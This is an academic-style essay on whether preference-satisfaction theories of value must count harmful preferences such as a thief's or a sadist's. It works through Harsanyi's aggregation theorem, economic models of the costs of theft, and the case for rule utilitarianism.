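# Preferences that harm other people: a problem for preference theories of value and for machines that learn what people want

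## Preference satisfaction as a theory of value, and the objection from harm

According to a preference theory of value, what is good for people depends on what they prefer. In the most common form, the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, whether or not it brings her pleasure. Preference utilitarianism adds that the right act or rule is the one that satisfies preferences most in total, with each preference weighted by its strength. Economists use such ideas to judge policies, many moral philosophers defend them, and engineers now train AI systems to predict what people prefer and to act on it.

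Much of the appeal of preference theories is that they respect people's own judgement and don't need an expert to decide what things are truly worth. The philosophers Fehige and Wessels (1998), who hold the view themselves, use spinach as an example in *Preferences*. Popeye likes spinach, so other things being equal, the world would be slightly better if somebody gave him some. Mary doesn't like it, and it serves none of her other aims, so nobody is obliged to give her any.

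But people also want things that hurt others. A thief wants someone else's wallet, and a sadist wants someone else's pain. If satisfying preferences is what matters, then it seems to matter that these two get what they want, and a theory motivated by respect for people implies that there are reasons to rob or torture them. Some critics think this refutes the theory. Defenders think they can weigh such preferences, restrict them or leave them out. It is hard to judge who is right without knowing what a preference is, how to measure one, and which of several claims about its value is in dispute.

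### Preferences, their strength, and utility

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, treat a preference as a relation between a person and two alternatives. A desire has only one object. If a life went well in proportion to the number of desires satisfied, a woman who wanted both a bicycle and a good job would gain as much from getting the bicycle as from getting the job. Her preferences reflect the greater importance of the job, because she would rank having the job without the bicycle above having the bicycle without the job.

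One desire can be "stronger" than another in several senses. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided after much thought that he should quit and has gone to a doctor for help, but who nearly always lights up when the urge comes. His desire to smoke is stronger in that it usually determines what he does, and perhaps also in that he feels it more intensely. Yet if he could choose which desire would prevail, he would choose the desire to quit. Only strength in this last sense determines what he prefers. A violent man's overpowering urge is therefore not automatically a strong preference, though it may be one if he endorses it.

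A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. The numbers do not stand for amounts of feeling. A ranking alone does not show how much more she prefers one outcome to another, and the standard way to find out is to look at the gambles she would accept. For example, Ann might rank a job abroad above her present job, and her present job above unemployment. Suppose we assign the job abroad a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between keeping her present job and a gamble with a 70% chance of the job abroad and a 30% chance of unemployment, then her present job has a utility of 0.7. As Fehige and Wessels put it, her willingness to risk a good is supposed to show how good it is for her. The method works only if her choices are consistent in certain ways, and philosophers still argue about whether rationality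 requires that consistency. The scale is also arbitrary, since the endpoints could just as well have been 0 and 100.

### From pleasure to preference

The early utilitarians, and economists as late as William Stanley Jevons in the 1870s, understood utility as happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain. According to Harsanyi, economists gave up this view partly because they no longer believed its assumption that people do everything for pleasure. The other reason was that they could observe what people chose, whereas only introspection could reveal how happy people were.

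His own main argument is philosophical. People want real love, respect and success as well as pleasant experiences, and they would not settle for the illusion of having these things even if they could never tell the difference. Fehige and Wessels point out that if only pleasure counted, we would do people a favour by hooking them up for life, without warning, to a machine that produced it. Harsanyi adds that parents who make sacrifices for their children aim at the children's happiness, and that any satisfaction the parents get is secondary. Pleasure often depends on a prior desire, as when a fan enjoys her team's victory because she wanted the team to win.

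These are good arguments, but they apply to cruel preferences as well as kind ones. Once preferences about the outside world count, so do preferences about what happens to other people, and nothing in the argument so far lets us count the parents' love for their children but exclude a sadist's wish for his victim's pain. A hedonist, for whom only pleasure has value, need only worry about the thrill the sadist feels. On the preference theory, the sadist also gains when his victim suffers and he never hears of it.

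### What better information can correct

People often prefer things by mistake. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Drug A would be the best treatment and drug B would do almost nothing, but Ron's actual preference is for B because he believes it is the better drug. His informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi holds that ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences. An observer can often work out what they are from the person's other preferences, or from what people with more experience prefer. Ron presumably wants to get well, so an observer can infer that his informed preference is for A.

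Harsanyi also sets aside what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's apparent preference for washing again, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

Counting only informed preferences mostly fails to deal with the thief and the sadist, because informed preferences are free only of factual error. Harsanyi points out that if two people had all the relevant facts, any remaining difference between their preferences would come from their attitudes. A thief may know exactly what is in the wallet and what its loss will mean to the owner, and a sadist may want his victim's pain all the more because he knows it in detail. One could stipulate that no rational person wants such things, but Greaves and Lederman warn against stipulations of this type. If "rational" already includes a verdict about which lives are worthwhile, for instance that a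 life spent counting blades of grass is worthless, then the judgment of value comes from that verdict and the theory is no longer a preference theory. The warning applies equally to a built-in verdict against malice.

Some philosophers think a theory of value can rely on people's actual preferences, rather than those they would have if they were better informed. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that getting anything one wants for its own sake is good for one, to a degree equal to the intensity of the desire. He considers a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river that, unknown to him, is polluted. Quenching his thirst is good in itself for the man, but it is bad for him all things considered, because the illness that follows will frustrate many of his other desires. Heathwood can therefore explain why drinking is bad for the man without appealing to what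 he would want if he knew more. The distinction between value in itself and value all things considered matters more here than Heathwood's conclusion, because a thing can have some value in itself and still be something that nobody should bring about.

### Good for the person, good for the world, and right

Three claims tend to travel together under the heading of preference satisfaction:

- Satisfying a preference is good for the person who has it.
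- Satisfying a preference makes the world better.
- People ought to do whatever satisfies preferences most.

They are logically separate. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide utilitarianism in a similar way. Welfarism is the view that the value of a state of affairs depends only on how well off people are in it. Sum-ranking is the view that we should assess a state of affairs by adding up everyone's welfare. Consequentialism is the view that people should choose actions by the value of the resulting states of affairs. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others. A person who thinks welfare matters only when people deserve it can agree that revenge is good for the avenger but deny that it improves the world. A person who believes in rights can agree that an act would improve the world and still think it wrong. Harsanyi (1998), in *A preference-based theory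 of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality*, likewise treats how to live well from one's own point of view and how to live well morally as two different problems.

The claim about the person is also open to question. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. You might well prefer to save the forest without thinking that this would be better for you. If everything a person prefers counts as part of her own good, then she can never knowingly sacrifice her good for something else, which is absurd. If only some of her preferences count, then her well-being leaves out much of what matters to her, and it becomes unclear why morality should promote her well-being and ignore the rest. Sobel aims this dilemma at consequentialists who measure value by how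 far people's preferences are satisfied, and it also applies to hostile preferences. Someone who says that the sadist's preference doesn't count might mean that satisfying it does him no good, or that it does him good that morality should disregard.

### Comparing people and adding them up

To claim that a victim loses more than a thief gains is to compare the strengths of two people's preferences. Such comparisons are often easy in practice. Greaves and Lederman give the case of Donald, who donates five dollars so that a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net. He clearly gives up less than the child can expect to gain. It is harder to explain what makes this true using preferences alone. Ann's choices among gambles put her outcomes on a scale, but the scale's unit is arbitrary. If we multiply all of a thief's utilities by a thousand, they fit his choices exactly as well as before,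 but his gain is now far larger than everyone else's loss.

Harsanyi's answer is imaginative empathy. To compare two people, I imagine having the first one's circumstances together with her tastes, upbringing and temperament, then do the same for the second, and ask which I would prefer. He thinks people do this all the time, and tolerably well, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it more. Greaves and Lederman agree that preferences of this kind make sense but doubt they can support the theory. Depending on the details, they argue, the comparisons conflict with what people prefer for their own lives, leave far too many cases undecided, or commit the theorist to other claims that are hard to believe. This problem is unsolved, but it doesn't help either side in the dispute about harm, because critics who say that a theft does more harm than good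 make the same sort of comparison.

Suppose that the comparisons are possible. Why add the results? Harsanyi's best-known argument is a theorem, which he set out in 1955 and restated in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. It has three assumptions. Each person's preferences, including those among risky prospects, are consistent in the way that the gambling method requires. The moral ranking of outcomes is consistent in the same way. And if at least one person prefers one outcome to another, and nobody has the opposite preference, then the preferred outcome ranks higher morally. This last assumption is a strong form of the Pareto principle, which in its basic form is that an outcome everyone prefers is the better one. From these assumptions it follows that the moral ranking must have the form

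W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility, U₂ the second's and so on, and every weight a is greater than zero. If people are also to receive equal treatment, the weights are equal and W is a plain sum.

The result is striking because the assumptions look much weaker than utilitarianism. Harsanyi also reached it with a different argument. He argued that a rational person choosing between two societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in whichever they chose, would pick the one with the higher average utility.

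Amartya Sen questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, and Weymark later formalized his objection, which he describes in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* (Weymark 2013). According to this objection, the utilities in the theorem represent choices among gambles, and nothing shows that they measure how well off people are in the sense a utilitarian needs. If they don't, the theorem's sum of utilities is not a sum of welfare.

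The Pareto assumption matters most for the problem of harm because it places no limit on what the preferences are about. If a sadist prefers one outcome and everyone else is indifferent, that outcome counts as better. In real cases the victim is not indifferent, but the sadist's utility still enters the sum with a positive weight.

### The argument in premises

With these pieces in place, the objection can take a fairly exact form.

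1. Satisfying any preference has some value, and the stronger the preference, the greater the value.
2. Some people prefer things that harm others.
3. So there is some value in giving these people what they prefer, even though it harms others.
4. The values of different people's gains and losses add up.
5. The right thing to do is whatever produces the greatest total.
6. So if a preference for something harmful is strong enough, or enough people share it, then harming others is right.

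Steps 3 and 6 are separate conclusions. Step 3 is modest, since the victim's loss could still outweigh the value many times over, just as Heathwood's thirsty man gains something by drinking but ends up worse off. Some people will accept Step 3 with little discomfort for the thief but flatly reject it for the sadist, because they think a torturer who gets what he wants makes a bad situation worse.

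Step 6 is harder to accept. Suppose the victim of a harmful act loses 100 units of utility, and each person who wants it done gains 1. The act is wrong if 99 people want it done and right if 101 do. Because the total gain grows without limit as more people want the act done, it can exceed any loss to one person.

Preference utilitarians can still oppose harm. Victims have preferences too, usually strong ones, and in most real cases these will probably outweigh the preferences of the people who want to hurt them. The critic objects that a victim's protection depends on how many people want to hurt her and how badly they want to, when it seems that neither should affect it.

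### The thief, the sadist and the prude

Harmful preferences differ in kind, and a reply that works for one kind may not work for another. A good test for telling them apart is whether we can imagine the person getting what he wants without anyone being worse off.

A thief wants money and would be just as happy to get it from a source that left nobody poorer. The owner's loss is a side-effect harm, which the thief accepts in order to get something else. A sadist wants the victim's pain itself, so a harmless alternative would not satisfy him. He has a hostile preference, which is a preference for another person's harm or failure as such. Some forms of spite and envy are also hostile preferences.

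The prude is a different case. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. He wants her to live differently. He need not want her to suffer, and may even think he is doing her good. But if he gets his way, she loses a choice that most people would regard as hers.

The thief's preference has the same structure as many innocent ones. Someone who applies for a job wants it and accepts that the other applicants will not get it. So the fact that one person's gain excludes another's cannot by itself explain why theft is worse than fair competition. The sadist and the prude both have what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences, which are about what other people should have or do. Parents who want their children to be happy have external preferences too, so a rule against counting such preferences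 would also exclude theirs.

### Which premise each reply denies

One reply rejects none of the premises. Its defenders accept step 6 as a conditional but deny that its condition is met in practice. They say that a full count of the losses, including fear and insecurity among people who were not direct victims, will show that theft and cruelty almost never produce the greatest total.

Others reject premise 5 as a standard for single acts. In Harsanyi's own version, as Weymark describes it, people first choose the moral code whose general acceptance would produce the greatest total utility, and then pursue their own interests within its limits. On this view, a theft can be wrong even when it would raise total utility, because a code that permitted such thefts would lower it.

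One could reject premise 2 by arguing that hostile preferences always depend on ignorance or confusion, so no fully informed person would have them. The limits of information make this claim doubtful for the sadist, and it is hardly plausible for a clear-headed thief.

Those who would leave some preferences out of the count reject premise 1. In his essay in Sen and Williams's volume, Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His later work removes all external preferences from the social utility function, though it allows that some may remain in a person's own utility function. He therefore rejects the inference from "good for the person" to "better for the world". The economist Ng similarly argues that social evaluation should ignore a person's concern for other people's welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, where it makes that person's preferences diverge from his or her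 own welfare. Neither proposal excludes the thief's preference, because it is a preference for money.

Finally, people who start from rights or liberty reject the second half of premise 1, that a preference's strength determines how much it matters, and many of them also reject premise 5. Sen and Williams point out that a thing might have value only if someone wants it, without having more value the more strongly people want it. On that view, Mr A's weak preference about his own reading can matter more than his strong preference about Ms B's.

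## Theft as a test of weighing gains against losses

A preference utilitarian who has no special rule against theft can condemn it only if people lose more from it than they gain. Whether they do depends partly on how rich the thief and the victim are, so we need some assumption about how much money matters to each. Economists often assume that a person's utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. Each doubling of her wealth then adds about 0.69 to her utility, and an extra dollar matters less the more she already has. She would be indifferent between keeping what she has and tossing a coin that will either double it or halve it.

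To add the logarithms of two people's wealth, we must also assume that money matters equally to both of them when they are equally wealthy. This is a natural starting assumption, and it doesn't obviously favour the thief.

### Two people and $500

Suppose the thief and the victim have $10,000 each, and the thief takes $500. His utility rises by ln(10,500/10,000), or 0.0488, and hers falls by ln(10,000/9,500), or 0.0513. The total falls by 0.0025, so the theft is wrong by a small margin. If money mattered about 6% more to the thief than to the victim, the total would rise. It's hard to see how anyone could rule that out. The theft is poor evidence of how much money matters to him, since he may have stolen because he badly wanted the money or because he expected to get away with it.

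Now suppose the thief has $1,000 and the victim has $100,000. The same $500 raises his utility by 0.405 and lowers hers by 0.005. He gains about eighty times what she loses, so small doubts about how to compare their utilities no longer matter. If these two are the only people affected, a preference utilitarian has to approve of the theft.

There is a general rule behind these figures. If the thief has T, the victim has V and the amount is x, the sum of the logarithms rises when

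(T + x)(V − x) > TV

which simplifies to x < V − T. In other words, a theft raises the total whenever the amount is smaller than the gap between the two fortunes. The total is highest when the thief has taken half the gap, which in this case is $49,500. So the theory doesn't merely excuse a small theft from someone who will hardly notice it. It recommends a much bigger one.

The same result holds for any utility function, not only the logarithm, as long as both people share it and extra money adds less utility the richer someone is. A utilitarian who wants to condemn the theft must therefore find harms beyond the transfer itself.

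### What the transfer leaves out

Suppose news of the theft spreads, and 1,000 neighbours each lose 0.0005 to fear and new locks. Together they lose 0.5. The theft had added 0.4, so the total now falls by 0.1. For a neighbour with $10,000, a loss of 0.0005 is equivalent to losing $5. If each had lost less than $4, the theft would still have raised the total.

It would help to know how large such losses are. Spending on locks is fairly easy to measure. People spent roughly $6 billion on them in 1997, according to a book review from the Independent Institute. Fear is much harder to measure, which is partly why the estimates of the cost of crime in the *Public Sector Economics Example Bank*, a set of teaching examples, leave it out.

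The economist Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of these costs in a 1967 essay, later reprinted as Tullock (2008), *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Economists deplored monopolies and tariffs, yet studies kept finding that they cost very little. The studies treated the money a monopolist takes from customers as a transfer, which makes one side richer and the other poorer by the same amount. Tullock replied that people spend real resources trying to win or prevent such transfers, and he used theft to illustrate this. In a passage that Makovi (2015) quotes in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, he grants that theft "is a pure transfer, and has no welfare cost". The cost comes from the possibility of theft, which leads thieves to spend time and money breaking in and owners to spend time and money keeping them out. These efforts largely cancel each other out.

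Usher (1987), in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, divides the social cost of theft into four parts:

- what the thief could have produced if he had spent his time on something else;
- what the victim could have produced in the time she spends on defence;
- whatever the thief destroys along the way;
- the deadweight loss, which is the value of worthwhile production and trade that theft discourages.

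Makovi objects to calling any of this a loss to society, because lock manufacturers are members of society too and they profit from burglary. If somebody gains, he argues, economics alone can't establish that society as a whole is worse off, and money spent on locks is just another transfer, from householders to locksmiths. He is right that the money doesn't vanish, but the labour and metal are used up, and without burglars the locksmith could have made something people wanted for its own sake. If he would have earned about the same doing that, he gains almost nothing from burglary, while the householder has paid for a lock she would rather not have needed. Makovi's deeper objection, to adding up different people's gains and losses at all, is the familiar problem of interpersonal comparison, which favours neither side.

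### Competition among thieves

The example so far assumes that the thief keeps the full $500. Later economists argued that thieves as a group keep much less. Friedman explains why in *Crime* by comparing theft with washing dishes. If stealing pays better, some dishwashers will become thieves. As their numbers grow, the easy targets run out and owners buy alarms and guard dogs, so each theft takes more work. Dishwashers stop switching when the next one would do just as well by staying at work. A thief in that position spends time and effort worth as much as what he steals. He is no better off than if he had kept washing dishes, and his victim has lost $500, so her loss is also a loss to society.

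Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, put this as a formula. If C is the value of the goods and L is the value of what the thief gives up in order to steal them, then

cost of theft = C − C + L = L

The victim loses C, the value of the stolen goods, and the thief gains C. These cancel out, leaving L as the waste. With perfect competition L equals C, so the value of the stolen goods measures the waste.

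This makes some thefts from the rich a net loss even without counting the neighbours' fear. If our poor thief could have earned $500 in the time it took him to steal it, he gains nothing by stealing, and the total falls by the victim's 0.005. But the total falls only if he could have earned more than $492.50 lawfully. If he could have earned only $300, stealing would leave him with $1,500 rather than $1,300, a gain of 0.143, which is far more than her loss. Friedman allows that unusually skilled thieves keep some net gain, and the same goes for people who would earn very little at anything else. Competition therefore does least to cancel the gain when the thief is poor and has few other options, which is the case that originally troubled the utilitarian.

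The average loss per theft is also different from the loss that one more theft would cause. People buy locks because there are many burglars. If a town suffers a hundred burglaries a year and its residents lose 50 units of utility to fear and precautions, they lose an average of 0.5 per burglary. But preventing one burglary wouldn't necessarily save them 0.5, because they might still buy just as many locks.

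Shoplifting from large chains is an everyday example of this problem. According to Econlib's *Would Hasan Piker Steal a Car*, a 2026 commentary, the writer Jia Tolentino admitted in an interview to shoplifting lemons from Whole Foods, and the streamer Hasan Piker implied that he might steal a car if there were no consequences. The commentary objects that if everyone did this, shops would raise their prices or leave high-crime neighbourhoods, and people who were already badly off would often suffer most. Widespread theft may well have these effects, but stealing one lemon does not make a shop close.

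Cowen and Tabarrok discuss a similar difficulty. They imagine an economy in which people waste resources seeking transfers in two hundred small industries. Stopping the waste in any one industry wouldn't noticeably benefit consumers, though stopping it in all of them would. An economist who judges the cases one at a time will therefore tolerate too much waste, so Cowen and Tabarrok suggest a general prohibition, perhaps a constitutional one. This is sensible advice for legislators, but it doesn't give the shoplifter a reason to think that stealing her one lemon lowers the total, because she isn't choosing for everyone.

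### When the thief could have paid

Another way to deny that theft is worthwhile is to compare it with what else the thief could have done. The judge and legal scholar Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, describes theft as a way of bypassing the market. He imagines a jewel worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to someone who steals it. In a sense the jewel has gone to the right person, but the thief could have bought it at any price between those figures, and both would have come out ahead. Courts also rarely know what a thing is worth to anyone, whereas a sale shows that the buyer values it more than the seller does. So Posner wants a penalty large enough to make stealing the jewel a worse deal than buying it, such as $11,000 if the thief were certain to be caught.

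Economists have long disputed whether a calculation like this should include the thief's gain. Curry and Doyle (2016), in *Integrating Market Alternatives into the Economic Theory of Optimal Deterrence*, argue that the dispute rests partly on an artificial assumption. The leading models give a potential criminal two options, to commit the crime or to go without. Curry and Doyle add a third option, getting the same thing through voluntary trade. In their model, maximising total utility is then equivalent to minimising the costs of crime.

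Posner's example of the jewel shows why this might be so. Suppose that stealing and guarding it take $600 worth of effort, and that the alternative is a sale for $5,000. For simplicity, suppose also that a dollar matters equally to both people.

| | Thief or buyer | Owner | Wasted effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft | +10,000 | −1,000 | −600 | +8,400 |
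| Sale | +5,000 | +4,000 | 0 | +9,000 |

The theft looks like a large improvement over nothing happening, but it is $600 worse than the sale, which is just the cost of the crime. The thief's pleasure in the jewel doesn't affect the comparison with the sale, because he would have had the jewel either way. A utilitarian can therefore count the thief's gain in full and still find no reason to favor the theft.

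I think this is the best utilitarian answer to ordinary theft by people who could have paid.

The argument that theft bypasses a market works less well when the thief takes cash, since nobody can buy $500 for less than $500. Posner replies that such a thief bypasses a different market, the one in which he could have sold his labour, which brings back the question of what his labour would fetch. The table also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Stealing the jewel is like buying it for $5,000 and then stealing the money back. With logarithmic utility, taking the money back raises total utility if the thief is much poorer than the owner.

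Posner avoids this difficulty because he measures value by what people will pay. If a man with no money takes his neighbour's car, he doesn't value it more than the neighbour in Posner's sense, because he couldn't have met the neighbour's price. Posner admits that the car might still give the man more satisfaction. A preference utilitarian can't use this argument, because she counts the strength of preferences, and having no money doesn't make a man's preference weak.

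### Theft from necessity

Some people steal because they have no decent alternative. Posner imagines a starving hiker, lost in the woods, who breaks into an empty cabin and eats the food there. Because the hiker can't negotiate with the absent owner, Posner accepts that this theft makes society richer, and he thinks a legal defence of necessity would probably succeed. Curry and Doyle likewise find that necessity can sometimes be a partial defence. They ignored the thief's gain on the grounds that he could have traded for the same thing, which the hiker couldn't do.

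Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, is a harder case for Posner. He steals bread for his sister's starving children. The baker is there to sell it, but Valjean can't afford it, so measured by willingness to pay, his theft looks like the theft of the car. A preference utilitarian, though, would give the children's hunger the same weight as hunger in the woods.

The economist MacLeod (2023), in *Optimal Deterrence, Inequality and the Jean-Valjean Effect*, models people in Valjean's position by adding a minimum level of consumption to the logarithm:

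U = ln(c − c₀) − V(l)

Here c is what the person consumes, c₀ is the least he can accept, and V(l) is the utility he loses by spending effort l on crime. As c falls towards c₀, his utility falls without limit. Suppose the thief in the earlier example has $1,000 to live on and needs $990. Another $500 raises ln(c − c₀) by 3.9 rather than 0.4, so his gain now far exceeds the neighbours' loss of 0.5.

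MacLeod's own subject is punishment. He treats the risk of punishment as a tax on the proceeds of crime, and for a simple version of V(l) he finds that the person's criminal effort is

l = (N + √(N² + 4)) / 2

where N is the income he still needs in order to reach the minimum, divided by what crime pays per unit of effort after the "tax". Suppose he is short by 3 and crime pays 2. Then N is 1.5 and his effort is 2. If harsher punishment cuts the return to 0.8, N rises to 3.75 and his effort doubles to 4, because he now has to steal more to get by. For someone who already has 3 more than the minimum, the same change cuts effort in half, from 0.5 to 0.25. MacLeod calls the failure of punishment to deter desperate people the Jean Valjean effect.

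There is little evidence that harsher punishment increases theft. Most of the estimates MacLeod collects suggest that more deterrence reduces property crime on average, though the margins of error are wide and an average could hide some people who respond the other way. MacLeod and Rivera (2024), in *Positive Incentives*, point to workers in Quebec's underground economy, who worked fewer hours when that work paid better. But these workers were evading income tax, for instance on house renovations, and their behavior may not tell us much about burglars. The evidence that income reduces crime is stronger. MacLeod cites research showing that crime rose significantly among young people who lost social security income at 18.

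MacLeod doesn't mean to justify theft, and assumes from the outset that the crimes he studies harm society more than they benefit the criminal. It would also be risky to treat c₀ as a measure of how badly off someone is. MacLeod and Rivera say that it describes behaviour rather than physical need, and that it could apply to a wealthy white-collar criminal with a target standard of living. On that reading, a banker who can't imagine life without his yacht would have as strong a claim as a man who can't feed his family. A preference utilitarian who finds this absurd has to explain why the banker's preference is weaker than it looks, because the formula doesn't provide an explanation.

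### A gift, a purchase and a tax

MacLeod concludes that the cheapest way to deal with crime is often to combine punishment with payments to the neediest people. If $500 does a poor man so much good, there are ways other than theft to get it to him.

The rich woman might instead give him the money. The gains and losses from the change in wealth are the same as in the theft, +0.405 for him and −0.005 for her, but the gift also satisfies a preference of hers, and gifts don't lead other people to buy locks. Or she might pay him $500 to paint her fence. He has to do the work, but presumably they both prefer the bargain to no bargain, since they agreed to it.

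A tax is more like theft, because she may not want to pay it. MacLeod notes that economists typically put the extra cost of public funds at about 0.3 per unit transferred. If she bears that cost as well, she loses $650 and he gains $500, and the total rises by 0.399, almost as much as in the original theft. She knows in advance what she will owe, so she doesn't have to fear an unexpected loss. But taxes also have hidden costs. Tullock's argument applies to government transfers as well as to burglary, since people will spend money to obtain them or to avoid paying for them.

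A preference utilitarian can object that theft is usually a bad way to help the poor, and that gifts and taxes do it better. This is a good objection to a society that relies on theft to help its poor, but a weaker one to the individual thief, who can't pass a tax law or make anyone generous. If he can only steal the $500 or leave it where it is, the existence of a better policy doesn't make stealing the worse option.

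### The secret theft

Suppose a man with $1,000 takes $500 from a woman with $100,000. She never notices, and nobody else finds out. The theft takes him a minute, in which he could have earned almost nothing. He never steals again, he breaks nothing, and nobody copies him or buys a lock in response. The case has none of the losses that reversed the earlier verdict, and the total still rises by 0.4.

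A secret theft still has a victim. Posner makes this point about an undetected counterfeiter, who takes from everyone who pays slightly higher prices because of the extra money in circulation. But the calculation already includes the woman's loss, which is 0.005.

A preference theorist, unlike a hedonist, can reply that if the sadist can gain from suffering he never hears about, the woman can lose from a theft she never hears about, because she preferred not to be robbed. Her loss may therefore be greater than the loss of $500. But to match the thief's gain, it would have to be as bad for her as losing a third of her fortune, about $33,000, and few people care that much about a theft they will never discover. The utilitarian could also count everyone else's preference that nobody should steal. With enough people, these preferences would outweigh the thief's gain, but the utilitarian would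 then also have to count people's preferences about what Ms B reads.

No real thief can be sure that his theft will stay secret. Suppose that discovery would cause the full 0.5 of fear and expense among the neighbours. Leaving aside the thief's own punishment, the theft still raises the expected total unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. If the news would frighten 10,000 people rather than 1,000, that threshold drops to 8%. The risk of discovery is therefore a strong reason against many thefts, but only a weak one against some.

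To condemn this theft, a preference utilitarian has to judge rules instead of single acts, or refuse to count the thief's gain. A utilitarian might add, plausibly, that thefts like this are rare and that people who think they have found one are usually wrong. But this only means that a thief will probably misjudge the gains and losses, and this thief has judged them correctly.

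## Two answers to profitable theft

A preference utilitarian who wants to condemn the secret theft has two options. She can judge rules instead of single acts, so that a theft is wrong if the best rules forbid it, even if this particular theft turns out well. Or she can keep judging single acts but refuse to count the thief's gain. Philosophers have mostly worked on the first answer, and economists have argued about the second since the late 1960s.

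### One rule for everyone

According to the encyclopedia article *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), George Berkeley in 1712 was arguably the first philosopher to propose judging rules. He thought people should use the good of mankind as their guide when they make moral rules, but should simply follow the rules in ordinary life.

Harsanyi (1985) defines the two theories more exactly in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*. An act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one with the highest expected social utility in the existing situation. A rule utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that follows the correct rule, meaning the rule that would produce the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations.

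Both theories aim to maximise the same total, W, but they hold different things fixed. Call a person's plan for every situation she might face her strategy. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's strategies as given and chooses her own, s₁, to maximise

W(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A rule utilitarian chooses one strategy, s, for all the rule utilitarians at once. She maximises

W(s, s, …, s, t)

where t stands for the behaviour of everybody else, which she can't change.

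Harsanyi illustrates the difference with a vote, in his essay in the volume that Sen and Williams edited. A thousand people strongly favour a measure, 800 will vote against it, and voting is a slight nuisance. If the thousand are act utilitarians, each will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to turn out, because her vote decides the result only in that case. Such an exact turnout is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails. If they are rule utilitarians, they choose between everyone voting and nobody voting, so they all vote and the measure passes. The same reasoning applies to the shoplifter and her lemon, because a rule utilitarian chooses for every shopper who reasons as she does.

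Harsanyi thinks a bigger advantage of rule utilitarianism is that it takes account of what people expect. In his example, if morality let people break a promise whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it, nobody could rely on promises very much, and people would be less willing to work now for payment later. Property seems to work the same way, since people produce more and guard less when they expect to keep what they have. A single theft barely affects that expectation, so an act utilitarian finds little harm to count, but a rule permitting such thefts would weaken it for everybody.

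### Would the best rule make an exception?

One objection is that the best rule will have exceptions. Suppose we start with a rule against all theft. The starving hiker seems to justify an exception for people who would otherwise die. Then someone proposes another for secret thefts from much richer people. If every such exception improves the rule, we end up with a rule that permits exactly those thefts that raise total utility, and judging rules becomes an indirect way of judging acts.

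Many philosophers have found this objection decisive. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, recalls that new kinds of rule utilitarianism multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s. Critics then argued that these theories either collapsed into act utilitarianism or always gave the same verdicts as it did, and their popularity soon ended. Brandt and Lyons had tried to show that the two theories are equivalent. Harsanyi replied in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* that this claim is "definitely false", because it ignores the effects of rules on expectations and incentives.

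Harsanyi's reply depends on publicity. To test an exception, he asks what would happen if everyone in society knew that morality permitted it. Even if a theft stayed secret, the rule permitting it could not, because everyone is meant to follow it. He adds that anyone could, in principle, work out the best rules for herself, so even an unannounced exception would become known.

Suppose a town has 10,000 households with about $10,000 each, and the exception leads to ten secret thefts a year. If each theft raises total utility by 0.4, as in the original case, the gain is 4. But everyone now knows that decent people will rob them if the conditions are right. If the worry and precautions cost each household the equivalent of $5, each loses 0.0005 in utility, for a total loss of 5. The exception therefore lowers total utility, even though none of the thefts is ever discovered.

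An exception for the starving hiker would probably pass the same test. Few hikers get lost and starve, the owner can usually tell afterwards whether the emergency was real, and hardly anyone would buy a better lock to keep starving hikers out. Harsanyi says that the best rule for promises might excuse people who could keep their promises only with excessive hardship. So a rule utilitarian has a reason to treat the hiker differently from the secret thief, even though both thefts raise the total.

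She can also appeal to better ways of helping the poor, such as taxes, which an individual thief can't bring about. A rule utilitarian compares whole moral codes, as Harsanyi points out, and one available code forbids theft and requires the rich to help the poor. A code that allows secret theft would have to do better than that one, and it probably wouldn't.

This is a good reply to the claim that the two theories are equivalent, but it is less clear that it gives the secret thief a reason to stop. Suppose he works out the exception and tells nobody. Nobody's expectations change, so if he doesn't steal, he gives up a gain of 0.4 to prevent a fear that no one would feel. Harsanyi can say that morality is about what everyone in the thief's position should do, and that the thief can't exempt himself just because he is alone. But if the point of morality is to satisfy preferences, it's fair to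 ask why he should follow a rule when doing so satisfies them less.

A second difficulty comes from t, the behaviour of people who aren't utilitarians. Owners already lock their doors because of ordinary burglars. If only one person in a thousand follows the utilitarian rule, an exception in that rule will hardly add to anyone's fears. Harsanyi's 1985 definition reduces the problem by including everyone who is morally motivated, presumably a much larger group. Still, the argument is weaker in a lawless town, where few people respect property, than in a law-abiding one.

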